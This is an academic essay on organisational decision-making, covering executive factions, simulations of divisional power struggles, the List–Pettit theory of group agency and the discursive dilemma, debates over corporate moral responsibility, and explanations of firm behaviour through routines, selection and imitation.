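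Fligstein (2000), in *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, found that firms were more likely to reorganise into separate divisions when their presidents came from sales or finance. Firms were also more likely to reorganise when they had diversified their products and when others in their industry had reorganised.

All of this could have happened without a finance faction, though. The president's own outlook may explain the reorganisation, as Hambrick and Mason would expect, or the directors may have chosen him because they already wanted it. To show that a faction was at work, one would need to know who had campaigned for him. Ocasio and Kim (1999), in *The circulation of corporate control*, do treat the choice of a chief executive as both a political contest and an ideological struggle. They studied large American manufacturers between 1981 and 1992 and concluded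 that how often control passes from one department to another depends on the firm's circumstances.

### Politics in eight computer firms

Budgets and careers show who won, but not how. In *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) studied eight private microcomputer firms in the San Francisco area in 1984 and 1985. They interviewed all 52 members of the firms' top teams and used their accounts to reconstruct one major decision at each firm. They defined politics as the often covert things that executives do to increase their influence, such as lobbying in private, withholding information and controlling agendas. They did not count open argument in meetings, however fierce.

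They also asked each executive to rate, from 0 to 10, how much influence every colleague had and how often the two had joined forces to push something through. They called a group a stable coalition if its members gave each other an average of at least 7 for joining forces. These groups lasted, so they were factions, though they had only two or three members.

| Firm (pseudonym) | Chief executive's lead in power over the next executive | Average alliance score | Executives in stable coalitions | What happened next |
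|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 5.2 | 100% | Sales flat |
| Alpha | 3.8 | 4.5 | 80% | Sales fell 1%, profits recovered |
| Cowboy | 3.1 | 5.2 | 85% | Closed |
| Neutron | 2.3 | 4.9 | 30% | Went bankrupt |
| Omicron | 1.2 | 3.8 | 33% | Sales rose 50% |
| Promise | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0% | Sales rose 500%, still losing money |
| Forefront | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0% | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0% | Sales rose 50%, sold shares to the public |

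Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found politics in firms where the chief executive held most of the power. March had thought that politics comes from conflict, but they found plenty of conflict in firms without politics. Zap's executives disagreed with each other more than those in any other team, but they did it in meetings, and the president decided if they could not agree. At First and Alpha, executives held what they called "outlaw" staff meetings behind the chief executive's back, because they thought they could not get anything done otherwise.

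Executives in the political firms kept allying with the same one or two colleagues, whereas March's theory would suggest that alliances shift from issue to issue. Their allies were usually about the same age, worked in the next office or came from the same previous employer. At First, for example, the heads of sales and marketing had adjoining offices in a building a mile from everyone else. But no factions formed at Promise or Zap, even though some executives at Promise had worked together before and several at Zap were much younger than the rest. Shared history and nearby offices seem to determine who joins whom once a dominant chief executive has given people a reason to take sides.

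These factions were not very effective. Every executive at First opposed the chairman's plan to change the firm's name. The heads of finance and marketing opposed it most actively, but they belonged to different factions and never thought of working together. At Alpha, the heads of research and sales both opposed making an IBM-compatible product, but the head of research believed that the head of sales was in favour, and neither approached the other. So in two of the most faction-ridden firms in the study, the head of the firm made the decision himself, against the wishes of his whole team. Alpha's executives did, however, use their outlaw meetings to get regular staff meetings back.

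The contrast between the two groups of firms is less clear than Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's account suggests. Forefront's alliance score was almost the same as Alpha's, and they classed Forefront as unpolitical mainly because of what people told them in interviews. They also drew their conclusions from the same eight firms they use as evidence, so the study does not test those conclusions. They acknowledge that politics could be either a cause or a result of poor performance. Neutron was already weak when it hired a new chief executive to take charge, and he then concentrated power in his own hands.

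### When a power struggle helps a firm adapt

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois thought politics was especially harmful in a fast-changing industry. In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Levinthal and Pham (2024) found that a contest for power can help a firm keep up with change under some conditions, though they showed this only in a computer simulation.

Their imaginary firm has three divisions, each in its own market. Headquarters makes two either-or choices for all three, such as which core technology to invest in and whether to judge divisions by growth or by profit. Each division makes seven either-or choices. In every period, each division tries reversing one of its choices and keeps the change if its results improve. Headquarters then reconsiders one of its own.

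Levinthal and Pham compared two ways for headquarters to choose the yardstick for judging a firm's divisions. In the political version, each division backs the yardstick that suits it and has influence in proportion to its share of the firm's current profit. In the collective version, a well-meaning boss picks the yardstick that gives the highest total profit, given what the divisions are currently doing. A parameter δ, from 0 to 1, sets how much the divisions' interests conflict over the yardstick. A division's payoffs are random numbers between δ/2 and 1 if the yardstick suits it, and between 0 and 1 − δ/2 if it doesn't. The yardstick therefore makes no systematic difference at δ = 0, while at δ = 1 a division's best possible payoff under the wrong yardstick is no better than its worst under the right one.

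While the markets stay the same size, the well-meaning boss does better, and the advantage grows with the amount of conflict. Divisions that benefit from the current yardstick earn more, gain power as a result, and use that power to keep the yardstick. When δ was above 0.5, the political firm ended up with the yardstick it started with about 85 percent of the time, although the starting choice was random.

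Levinthal and Pham then made one market, which started the same size as the others, grow steadily to 21 times its original size over 200 periods. In this version, the political firm did better at low and moderate levels of conflict. Suppose the present strategy suits the two older divisions, while the third is growing. The figures below are profits in millions of dollars.

| | Present strategy | Just after a switch | Once the divisions have adapted |
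|---|---|---|---|
| Two older divisions together | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Growing division | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| Whole firm | 39 | 36 | 41 |

The boss compares 39 with 36 and keeps the current strategy. He cannot see the 41, because the divisions will change their own policies only after he has changed the strategy. In the political firm, the growing division earns more than half of the profit, so it forces the switch for its own benefit, and the whole firm eventually gains. In the simulations, with δ between 0 and 0.3, political firms first changed strategy about 35 to 47 periods sooner than firms run by the well-meaning boss. They switched once the dissatisfied divisions' markets made up 60 to 65 percent of the total, while the boss waited until the figure was above 75 percent. When markets changed, giving each division one vote did much worse than either method, because two small divisions could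 keep outvoting a huge one.

The advantage disappears when conflict is high, because the old winners are so entrenched that a growing division takes longer to overcome them, and the boss can see more easily that a switch would be worthwhile. It also disappears if the divisions have no policies of their own to adapt, because the boss's comparison is then accurate and he does better at every level of conflict. So the result depends on the boss being unable to foresee how his divisions will respond. If he could, he would order the switch in the example without any power struggle.

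The simulation does not really contradict the findings from the computer firms, because Levinthal and Pham's divisions state their preferences openly and spend no time lobbying, whereas Eisenhardt and Bourgeois blamed the harm from politics mainly on secrecy and wasted time. The simulation also assumes that profitable divisions have more power and that headquarters obeys the stronger side, so it can show what would happen if coalitions decided, but not that they do.

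### Individuals with allies

Some factions can outlast their leaders, although an individualist may say that a faction is just a person with allies. Cyert and March would agree that only people are involved, and the individualist's description seems to fit the small factions in the computer firms. If the head of sales at First had resigned, his alliance with the head of marketing would probably have ended. The departments at Illinois, however, had a budget, a workload and a source of outside money that did not belong to any one professor, and they could keep all of these when a head stepped down. Similarly, if the head of production leaves, his successor will probably hold the chief executive to the promise about long production runs.

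Whether a faction is more than its leader therefore depends on what holds its members together. A bond of friendship ends when one of the friends leaves, but newcomers inherit a bonus scheme or a department's claim on the budget. Students of Allison's work say that decision makers "stand where they sit", which the National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* explains as adopting the position that goes with one's office.

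Another worry is that people identify factions by looking back from the result. Once a product has gone on sale, everyone who favoured it looks like a member of the winning side, even if they never spoke to one another. Levinthal and Pham count a division as part of the dominant coalition whenever it prefers the winning policy, which is harmless in a simulation but would be a poor way to identify a faction in a real firm. Ratings of power have a similar weakness. *Power within organizations* (2012) criticises the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of departments in industrial firms because Perrow asked managers how powerful each department was instead of examining how the firms made decisions. Managers may call the sales department powerful because they have watched it get its way, and then the rating cannot explain why it did. Pfeffer and Salancik's count of committee seats partly avoids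 this problem because it relies on records instead of memory. But a department may also get seats because it is large or well funded.

To get better evidence, a researcher could start before the decision, recording who is asking for money for the new product, who meets to plan its defence and what they have promised each other. The researcher could then check whether these people get their way more often than the merits of their proposals would predict. Another test is to look at cases in which the leader leaves for reasons unrelated to the dispute. If the group keeps winning under a successor from outside, with no history on either side, something beyond the leader matters. If its projects stall within a few months, its success probably depended on the leader. Researchers could also study leaders who change departments. If the executive who championed the launch moves from sales to support,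 and sales keeps winning without her, the department had more to do with the launch than she did.

Researchers would need to separate the power of a department from the power of the posts within it. Welbourne and Trevor (1996) set out to do this for decisions about how to grade jobs in *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*. Researchers would also need to compare projects backed by an organised group with similar projects that had no such backing, since a launch might go ahead under a new head of sales because it was already in the annual plan. Retirements at a fixed age would be good cases to study, because nobody times them to suit a product launch.

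## The case that the corporation is itself an agent

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure, whereas Cyert and March wrote that people have goals and collectivities do not. The structure French described consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for what those people have to do before the result counts as the company's decision. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), French thought that this structure subordinates people's separate acts and intentions and combines them into a corporate decision.

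Suppose a board of three votes to borrow $5 million for a new warehouse. One director expects sales to grow, another wants to please the chairman, and the third wants the meeting to end. We can describe this as three people raising their hands for three private reasons. Under the company's rules, a majority vote is a decision of the company only if it is taken at a board meeting, as this one was, and the proposal gave expected growth as the reason to borrow. So on French's view, the same event is also the company deciding to borrow because it expects to grow.

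An organisation chart can be a poor guide to who decides, though. At Alpha, one of the computer firms in Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's study, executives held meetings behind the chief executive's back that no chart would have shown. French's structure could be widened to include unwritten rules, but then it may just describe whatever people in the firm happen to do. A bigger problem is that French explains how an act comes to be the company's without showing that the company has aims and beliefs to go with it. A rule can turn a signature into a company's act even in a shell company with one director and no staff.

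### What an agent needs

According to Fourie, Christian List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like them to be, and can interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. List and Philip Pettit apply the same test, which does not require consciousness, to groups. As Andric (2014) explains in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?*, a group qualifies if it has beliefs and desires and can process them and act on them.

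Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, treats flexibility as important to agency. He does not count a sunflower as an agent, because it turns to follow the sun but can cope with almost no other change. He does count a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. The robot scans the table and adjusts its grip to each object's size, shape and distance. In bad light it may misjudge where a glass is, or knock it to the floor, but it is still an agent if it is reliable in normal conditions.

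Many groups fail this test even when their members work together. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share an aim and a plan, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company is different because it has standing procedures for making new plans. If the rival withdrew its product a month before the launch, those procedures would determine who met, what they looked at and how they reached a decision, and most of this would stay the same even if several staff had left.

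An agent's beliefs also have to be reasonably consistent to guide its actions. Groups often form their beliefs by voting, which can produce inconsistent beliefs.

### Three executives and two questions

Suppose the three executives accept that the firm should launch its new product if and only if the product is safe and will sell. They disagree about whether it meets these conditions.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should the firm launch it? |
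|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote on the launch itself, it fails by two votes to one. If they vote on each of the two conditions and launch when both pass, the firm launches a product that two of the three oppose. Both procedures are sensible, and all three executives are reasoning correctly. The results differ because different people make up the two majorities. A and B think the product is safe, A and C think it will sell, and only A thinks both.

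The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem first. They described a court of three judges who have to find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. If the judges split as the executives do, he loses when the court counts votes on the two issues and wins when it counts votes on liability. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that gives reasons for its decisions can run into it. The group can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

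### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule of a very broad kind can remove the problem. They considered a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "it is safe" and "it will sell", and also whether both are true. They assumed that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and asked whether a procedure that treats people and questions even-handedly could ensure that the group's judgements are too.

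| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of views that rational members might hold | A procedure that works only if the executives roughly agree |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap their sets of views with each other | Giving the chief executive's opinion extra weight |
| Systematicity | The group's verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Voting on safety and sales, then deducing whether to launch |
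| Completeness | The group accepts either each claim or its denial | Leaving the question of safety open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its denial | Holding that the product is safe and that it is not |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts | Agreeing that it is safe and will sell, but declining to conclude that both are true |

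The theorem is that no procedure satisfies all six conditions. The executives' votes are enough to prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat claims with equal support alike. The claims "it is safe", "it will sell" and "it is not both safe and going to sell" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that the product is not safe, that it will not sell, and that it is both safe and going to sell, which is also a contradiction.

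The same problem arises in larger groups. In a group with an even number of members, half may think the product safe and half may not, and the group would then have to accept both opinions or neither. A larger group with an odd number of members can be built from the three executives by adding people in pairs, one who thinks both claims are true and one who thinks both are false. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so their support stays equal and the same argument applies. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so the theorem also applies to two-thirds and unanimity rules.

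List and Pettit thought systematicity was the most disputable of the three conditions on the procedure. If safety is a reason for launching, it seems perverse to insist that the firm decide whether the product is safe and whether to launch it in exactly the same way. As a guide to what committees should do, then, the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It mainly shows that every group has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

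### What groups give up

Discussion sometimes brings people's views close enough together for majority voting to give consistent judgements. Suppose C comes to doubt that the product will sell, while still thinking it unsafe. The executives can now be lined up, with A accepting every claim, C accepting none and B in between. B is on the winning side of every vote, so the firm's judgements are the same as B's, and they are consistent because B's are. List proved that this happens whenever an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. But discussion does not reliably make such a line possible, and the executives' original views do not allow one.

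Groups can also require more than a majority. If a group facing three connected questions accepts only what more than two thirds of its members accept, it can never contradict itself. When fewer than a third reject each of three claims, at least one member must accept all three, and that person is assumed to be consistent. The drawback is that the group may have no opinion. All three executives would have to agree, so the firm would not judge the product safe or unsafe, and could not even decide against launching it. List and Pettit thought that most groups run like this would get nothing done.

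Companies more often give somebody authority. List and Pettit observed that directors implicitly have the job of keeping the company consistent, whatever its members think, and that shareholders can revolt if the directors do it badly. This arrangement makes the firm consistent, but it may weaken the claim that the firm is an agent. Pettit concedes that if one person decides everything, an observer could describe the result as an individual who has got other people to pursue her desires. A firm completely controlled by its founder is therefore a poor example of a group agent.

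The last option is to settle some questions first and deduce the rest, as a firm does when it votes on safety and sales and then deduces whether to launch. But the executives might disagree about which questions come first. They could keep the votes that the product is safe and that the firm should not launch it, and infer that it will not sell, which only B believes. Or they could keep the votes on sales and the launch, and infer that the product is unsafe, which only C believes. The executives must drop one of the three results to be consistent, but logic does not determine which one.

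### From consistency to a mind

The theorem is about procedures for combining judgements, and it does not prove that any group has a mind. It applies to three strangers on a jury for one afternoon as much as to a carmaker. It matters to List and Pettit because it undermines the view that a group's beliefs are only a summary of its members' beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, we mean only that all or most industrial workers are. If a firm's beliefs were a summary of this kind, they would sometimes contradict each other. A firm that avoids the contradiction must hold at least one belief that most of its members reject.

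In the launch example, an individualist can still say that A got her way. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a case in which nobody gets their way. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose giving up the rise, even though a majority accepts each condition. If the chair takes a vote on each condition and announces what follows, the group intends to give up the rise before any member does, and the members form their own intentions afterwards because the group has formed one.

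Pettit still accepts that the group's decision supervenes on the workers' attitudes, since workers with the same judgements and the same willingness to accept the procedure would reach the same decision. But the decision cannot be inferred from their opinions about the pay rise. An individualist can accept all of this and explain the decision by the fact that three people agreed to a rule and kept to it. The philosopher Moen goes further and denies that treating groups as agents helps to predict or explain what groups do, because their members act strategically.

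Pettit argues from consistent decisions to a mind by looking at how a group's decisions accumulate over time. Even if the group never discusses its reasons, its past decisions limit what it can sensibly do next. His example is a political party that votes on taxes in March, defence spending in June and other spending in September. A company can face the same problem. Suppose it cannot pay for both a new factory and its usual dividend without borrowing. Its first director wants the factory, no new debt and a smaller dividend. The second wants no debt and the usual dividend, so she would do without the factory. The third would borrow to have both. If they vote on these matters months apart, majorities will approve the factory, rule out new debt and keep the dividend, although the company cannot do all three.

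Pettit argues that a group with a purpose cannot keep making decisions that conflict with its earlier ones. Outsiders would laugh at it, members would lose faith in it, and its actions would work against each other. It also cannot drop an old commitment every time there is a conflict, since nobody would then take its commitments seriously. So it has to let past decisions guide new ones, even when most members would now prefer something else. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, and thinks it is "reasonable, even compulsory" to regard a group that does it as a subject with beliefs and intentions.

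This claim about what companies must do to survive is probably too strong. The firms in Cyert and March's account that keep reversing their stock policy can last for years. Pettit allows that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. People do too, and we still consider them agents. But if agency depends on how well a group keeps its decisions consistent, companies are agents to different degrees, and the same company may be an agent in its borrowing policy but hardly one in its warehouse management.

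Another difficulty is how a group becomes an agent in the first place. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could do this as a group unless they were already an agent. Perhaps they don't need to do it as a group. Each founder of a company can separately agree to follow its rules as long as the others do, and each later recruit can do the same when she signs her contract.

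### Speaking for the company

Pettit's later work puts less weight on voting and more on who speaks for a group. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that a company of merchants could organise itself by letting one person speak for all of them. Suppose a firm's authorised spokesperson says that it intends to leave the Spanish market. Her announcement creates that intention rather than reporting an existing one, because the staff are ready to act on what she says in the firm's name.

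Hobbes thought a majority vote could do the same job, but the discursive dilemma shows that majority votes can contradict each other. So Pettit suggests that the members construct a voice. In the simplest version, they take a provisional vote on each question and check it against the earlier ones. The three executives would vote that the product is safe and that it will sell, and then vote against launching it. They would then notice the contradiction and discuss which of the three votes to give up. Since their opinions do not settle this, they have to make a fresh choice, and Pettit takes this to be how a group forms a mind of its own. He adds in a note that the members "remain ultimately in charge", so the group can have its own mind without taking power from them.

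On Pettit's account, the members of a group agent must go along with it knowingly. He thinks humans never form a group agent the way bees do, serving the hive without any say in the matter. But members need not go along willingly. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still knows that she is helping to run the firm, and that is enough for Pettit.

A group with a voice can make commitments. If a shopkeeper tells a supplier that she means to order 10,000 units and then does not, she can say that she misjudged her own intentions or that she changed her mind. A company cannot use the first excuse, because its statement created the intention. It can also give up the second by making a promise. Suppose the firm in the example assures retailers that the product will reach them by 1 October. The retailers place orders because they believe it, and the firm's wish to keep those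 orders and its good name gives it a reason to meet the date even if a more attractive option comes up. A firm can also commit itself without saying anything. If it trades where everybody expects contracts to be kept, it has in effect promised to keep its own.

In the 2003 paper, Pettit had already argued that this ability makes some groups persons as well as agents. People can hold a company to what it has said, and it can answer with a justification or an excuse, whereas nobody can hold a dog to its beliefs. Pettit meant persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", with no senses or feelings and opinions only on matters connected with their purposes.

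He contrasts such groups with a country's population as it appears in an opinion poll. A poll may find majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. It would be silly to accuse the population of inconsistency, because nobody has the job of making its opinions fit together, but a political party with the same programme would deserve the criticism. The contrast seems right, but it doesn't show that every promise comes from a group agent. A shell company can sign a contract too, and the other side may be relying on the courts rather than on anything about the company. The better evidence of a group agent is a promise that a firm's staff still keep after everyone who made it has left, because the firm's procedures require it.

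### Fictions, bodies and double counting

Hobbes is also an early source for the view that corporate persons are fictions. In *Leviathan* (1651), he observed that even a bridge or a hospital can be a person in this sense, because an overseer can act in its name. The bridge has no wishes, but people agree to treat what the overseer does in that role as the bridge's acts. Similarly, he held that a crowd becomes one person when it has one representative, and that the unity belongs to the representative.

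Pettit can answer that a company differs from a bridge in two ways. The overseer's words don't affect how the bridge behaves, whereas a company's staff rearrange their work when its spokesperson announces a decision. And when several people construct the company's voice together, it may not express any one representative's own opinions. For example, if the worker-owners' chair announces that they will give up the pay rise, she is announcing something she voted against. Hobbes's account still seems right for the shell company, where only the director's mind is involved.

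The philosopher Manuel Velasquez attacked French more directly in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). In his view, an act originates in the agent who forms an intention and carries it out through bodily movements under that agent's direct control. A person can raise her arm just by deciding to. A corporation, he argues, has no mind to form an intention and no body that it controls in this way. Its employees have their own minds and move their own bodies, so corporate acts originate in them.

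Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, replies to the part of this objection that concerns bodies. Drawing on French and on List and Pettit, she defends a holist account and argues that a corporate agent is a material thing with nothing "ghostly" about it. Its parts are scattered and it depends on voluntary participants, but she denies that either fact makes it less material. This deals with the suspicion that corporate agents are spirits. Her reply less clearly answers Velasquez's point about control, because an employee, unlike an arm, can refuse an order. Even Pettit agrees that when a person's own aims conflict with her company's, she decides whether to act for the company.

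Velasquez returned to the subject in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), where he distinguished two kinds of intention. As Fourie explains it, a person has intrinsic intentions, which exist in a conscious mind, while a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Some as-if statements describe by analogy, as when someone says that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Others prescribe, as when a court declares that it will treat a company as if it had meant to deceive its customers. Velasquez also accused his opponents of an elementary mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Two people can carry a piano that neither could carry alone, but that does not mean a third party is carrying it.

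The worker-owners' case is harder to dismiss than the piano example, because the group accepts a conclusion that every member rejects, and will reason from it next month. Pettit also doubts that minds need special material. Brain cells are not mental in themselves, so their organisation must be what matters, and he sees no reason why people organised in the right way could not have the same effect. He considers two other possible requirements: that an agent's behaviour come from its internal organisation rather than remote control, and that something give its thoughts a definite content. He thinks companies meet both, because they form their judgements internally and express them in words whose meaning their members already know.

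Velasquez can accept the whole account of corporate organisation and still insist that only something conscious can have an intention. This is a disagreement about minds in general, and neither side has an argument that would persuade the other. It matters a lot for whether one can blame a company, but less for explaining the launch. Attributing an as-if intention to the firm would be useful if it reliably predicted what the firm would do next, even if Velasquez is right that the firm has no real intentions.

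Some critics worry that believers in corporate agents count the same intentions twice. If three executives each intend to launch a product, and the firm's intention consists of theirs, it seems arbitrary to count the firm as a fourth agent. One might as well count two of the executives together as a fifth. Pettit replies that the firm counts separately because its attitudes can differ from those of all its members, and Hess also rejects the double-counting charge. The reply works best when the firm's attitudes do differ in this way. If the executives agree about everything and the firm does what they all want, treating it as another agent seems to explain very little.

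Jensen and Meckling objected that a firm is a nexus of contracts and has no more purpose than the wheat market. Pettit's comparison of the poll with the party suggests an answer. Nobody can accuse the wheat market of breaking its word or contradicting itself, because no procedure makes its prices fit together into a policy. People do accuse companies of these things, and companies usually respond by explaining themselves or changing course. The market comparison still holds for the results of separate bargains, such as wages, and it would be a mistake to look for the company's reason for them.

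### Corporations as artificial agents

Computer scientists define an agent less strictly than philosophers do. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applies the word to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations fit this definition, and that people who worry about sharing the world with artificial agents have already shared it with them for a long time.

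An intelligent agent also needs knowledge and a way to reason from it. According to Kuipers, some of a company's knowledge is in its databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff, including their sense of how people do things there. Some of the company's reasoning follows fixed business processes, and some starts with one person's proposal, which others compare with the company's goals and priorities before anyone acts. In the example, the firm's sensors would include its sales figures, its actuators would include its factory, and its reasoning would include the executives' meeting.

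The textbook definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat, so a large company very likely meets it too. Kuipers writes that "a corporation is not a person" and would rather call it a legal agent than a legal person. He thinks corporations are probably not conscious, and concludes that without feelings such as guilt they cannot have a conscience. He also denies that they have imagination, which he thinks Apple got from its co-founder Steve Jobs. Companies can also split, merge and own one another. If a firm launches its product through a new subsidiary, it is hard to say how many agents were involved, and the definition does not settle the question.

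Kuipers thinks that a company's independence from its members is a matter of degree. In his view, a tiny firm's agency is practically indistinguishable from that of its founders, but a large firm is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple forced Jobs out in 1985, which would have been impossible if they had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was an agent, because a coalition of directors and managers could have removed him for reasons of their own. Kuipers accepts that the episode can be seen as office politics, but he thinks the politics was also how the company decided, much as competing signals in a brain can end with one neuron firing. To choose between the two descriptions, it would help to know whether a different group of directors and managers, facing the same results and rules, would also have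 forced him out.

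## The case that routines, selection and outside pressure decide

Many sociologists and some economists think that much of what companies do is not the aim of any individual, faction or company. Apple's forcing out of Steve Jobs was different, because somebody wanted him gone, whether it was a few directors, a coalition of managers or Apple itself. Everyone in a company has aims, but the result may match none of them, and the company may never have adopted it through any procedure. Staff can come to value a procedure for its own sake, or keep working in a certain way because they did so last year. Firms that don't suit their market can die out while others take their place, and managers can copy other firms.

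### Means that become ends

The sociologist Robert Michels described in *Political Parties* (1911) how an organisation can outgrow its purpose. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which workers had built for a revolution that would replace the existing social order. To do that it needed members, newspapers and funds, and paid officials to look after them. A general strike might lead the government to ban the party and seize its money, and the officials would then lose their jobs, so they advised patience. The party came to avoid anything that put it at risk.

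Michels's officials had ordinary motives, so individualists can easily accept his account. Robert Merton (1940), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, described a version that depends less on self-interest. An organisation makes a rule for some purpose, then trains its staff to follow the rule and promotes those who do. After some years, staff follow the rule even where it defeats the purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd's expedition.

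In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency Congress set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win local support, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies run its farm programme. It got the support, but the colleges and their allies mostly represented better-off farmers, and the agency ended up opposing other federal programmes for poorer ones. Selznick later wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand".

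Company managers also tend to insist that the organisation has its own requirements, such as continuity and growth, besides what its owners want, according to Geser (2002) in *Organizations as Social Actors*. Geser thinks private owners leave plenty of room for this, because their wish for a good return is too general to settle which technology to buy or which product to drop.

That generality also makes goal displacement hard to prove. If a firm's owners only ever wanted money, switching from bicycles to motorcycles doesn't displace their goal. Individualists object to explaining acts by an organisation's needs, which Astley and Van de Ven call the problem of reification. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Merton and Selznick, because they can say who acted and why at each step, and Selznick's account doesn't require anyone at the Tennessee Valley Authority to have wanted the final result.

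### Routines that carry decisions forward

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter assumed that firms mostly do what they did before. A firm's routines include how a clerk orders packaging, how managers set a price and how quickly the firm expands when profits are good. Even the search for something new can be a routine, as when a firm spends 6 percent of its sales on research every year.

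Routines can commit a company to a decision before its executives vote on it. Suppose the annual plan schedules a new product for October. In January the firm could drop it at no cost. Buyers then order parts in April, marketing staff book advertising in June, and sales staff promise stock to shops in August, all under contracts with cancellation penalties. By the time the three executives meet in September, the penalties total $5 million. An executive who expects the launch to lose $4 million should now vote for it, though she would have been right to vote against it in January. The staff who signed the contracts were following the plan, and none of them decided whether to launch.

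Nelson and Winter gave two reasons why routines last. The first is that a firm keeps its skills largely by using them, because much of the skill lies in how staff are used to responding to each other, which no manual records. The second is that a routine serves as a truce among staff over who does what and how hard they work, so anyone who proposes a change, however sensible, risks reopening the conflict.

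Good routines can also spread without anybody understanding them, because the profitable firms that use them grow and make up more of the industry. Firms sometimes copy their own routines on purpose. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) describes how the American chipmaker Intel standardised its factories in the late 1980s under a method called "copy exactly", which let it raise production much faster.

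The buyer in the example had no reason to refuse to order parts in April, because judging the product was not her job and the date in the plan was October. She could still have refused, and an individualist will say that a routine is only people acting, any of whom could stop. A routine is easier to break when one person has the authority to stop it, sees the evidence against it and would gain from acting on that evidence, but in large firms these are often three different people.

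### Selection among firms that cannot easily change

An industry can change a great deal even if no firm in it does. Suppose 150 retailers sell by catalogue and 50 sell in shops. Customers begin to prefer shops, so each year 20 percent of the catalogue firms close. A new firm with a shop replaces every retailer that closes, of either kind. After five years about 49 catalogue firms remain, and their share of the industry's firms has fallen from 75 percent to about 25 percent, though no manager changed how their firm sells.

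Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1977) argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that much organisational change happens through selection. They thought firms have great difficulty adapting because their money is tied up in specialised plant, their managers get incomplete information, and any reorganisation takes resources from some department, which will resist. Astley and Van de Ven describe the manager's role on this view as inactive or at most symbolic.

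The 1977 version did not really explain why firms should be so rigid. Hannan and Freeman gave a reason in 1984, which Burgelman summarises in *Strategy Is Destiny*. Customers, suppliers and employees prefer firms that are reliable and can account for what they do. Firms become reliable by developing routines and procedures, which make major changes difficult. So the firms that survive are the ones that find it hard to change, and inertia is a result of selection as well as a reason for it. Hannan and Freeman applied this mainly to a firm's core, meaning its stated goals, lines of authority, main technology and broad approach to the market. A firm that changes its core loses some of its reliability for a while and becomes almost as fragile as a new one.

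Later work made the argument more formal. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), Hannan, Polos and Carroll deduced that more significant changes to a firm's structure affect its risk of failure more, and that the risk rises the longer the reorganisation takes. In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), they proved that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations increases over time. These theorems follow from the theory's assumptions and are not evidence that the assumptions hold in a given industry.

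### Imitation

Most large banks have a chief risk officer. A bank might create the post because its regulator expects one, because a more successful rival has one, or because its new head of finance trained with people who consider the post normal. The bank's leaders may hardly discuss whether the officer would reduce its losses.

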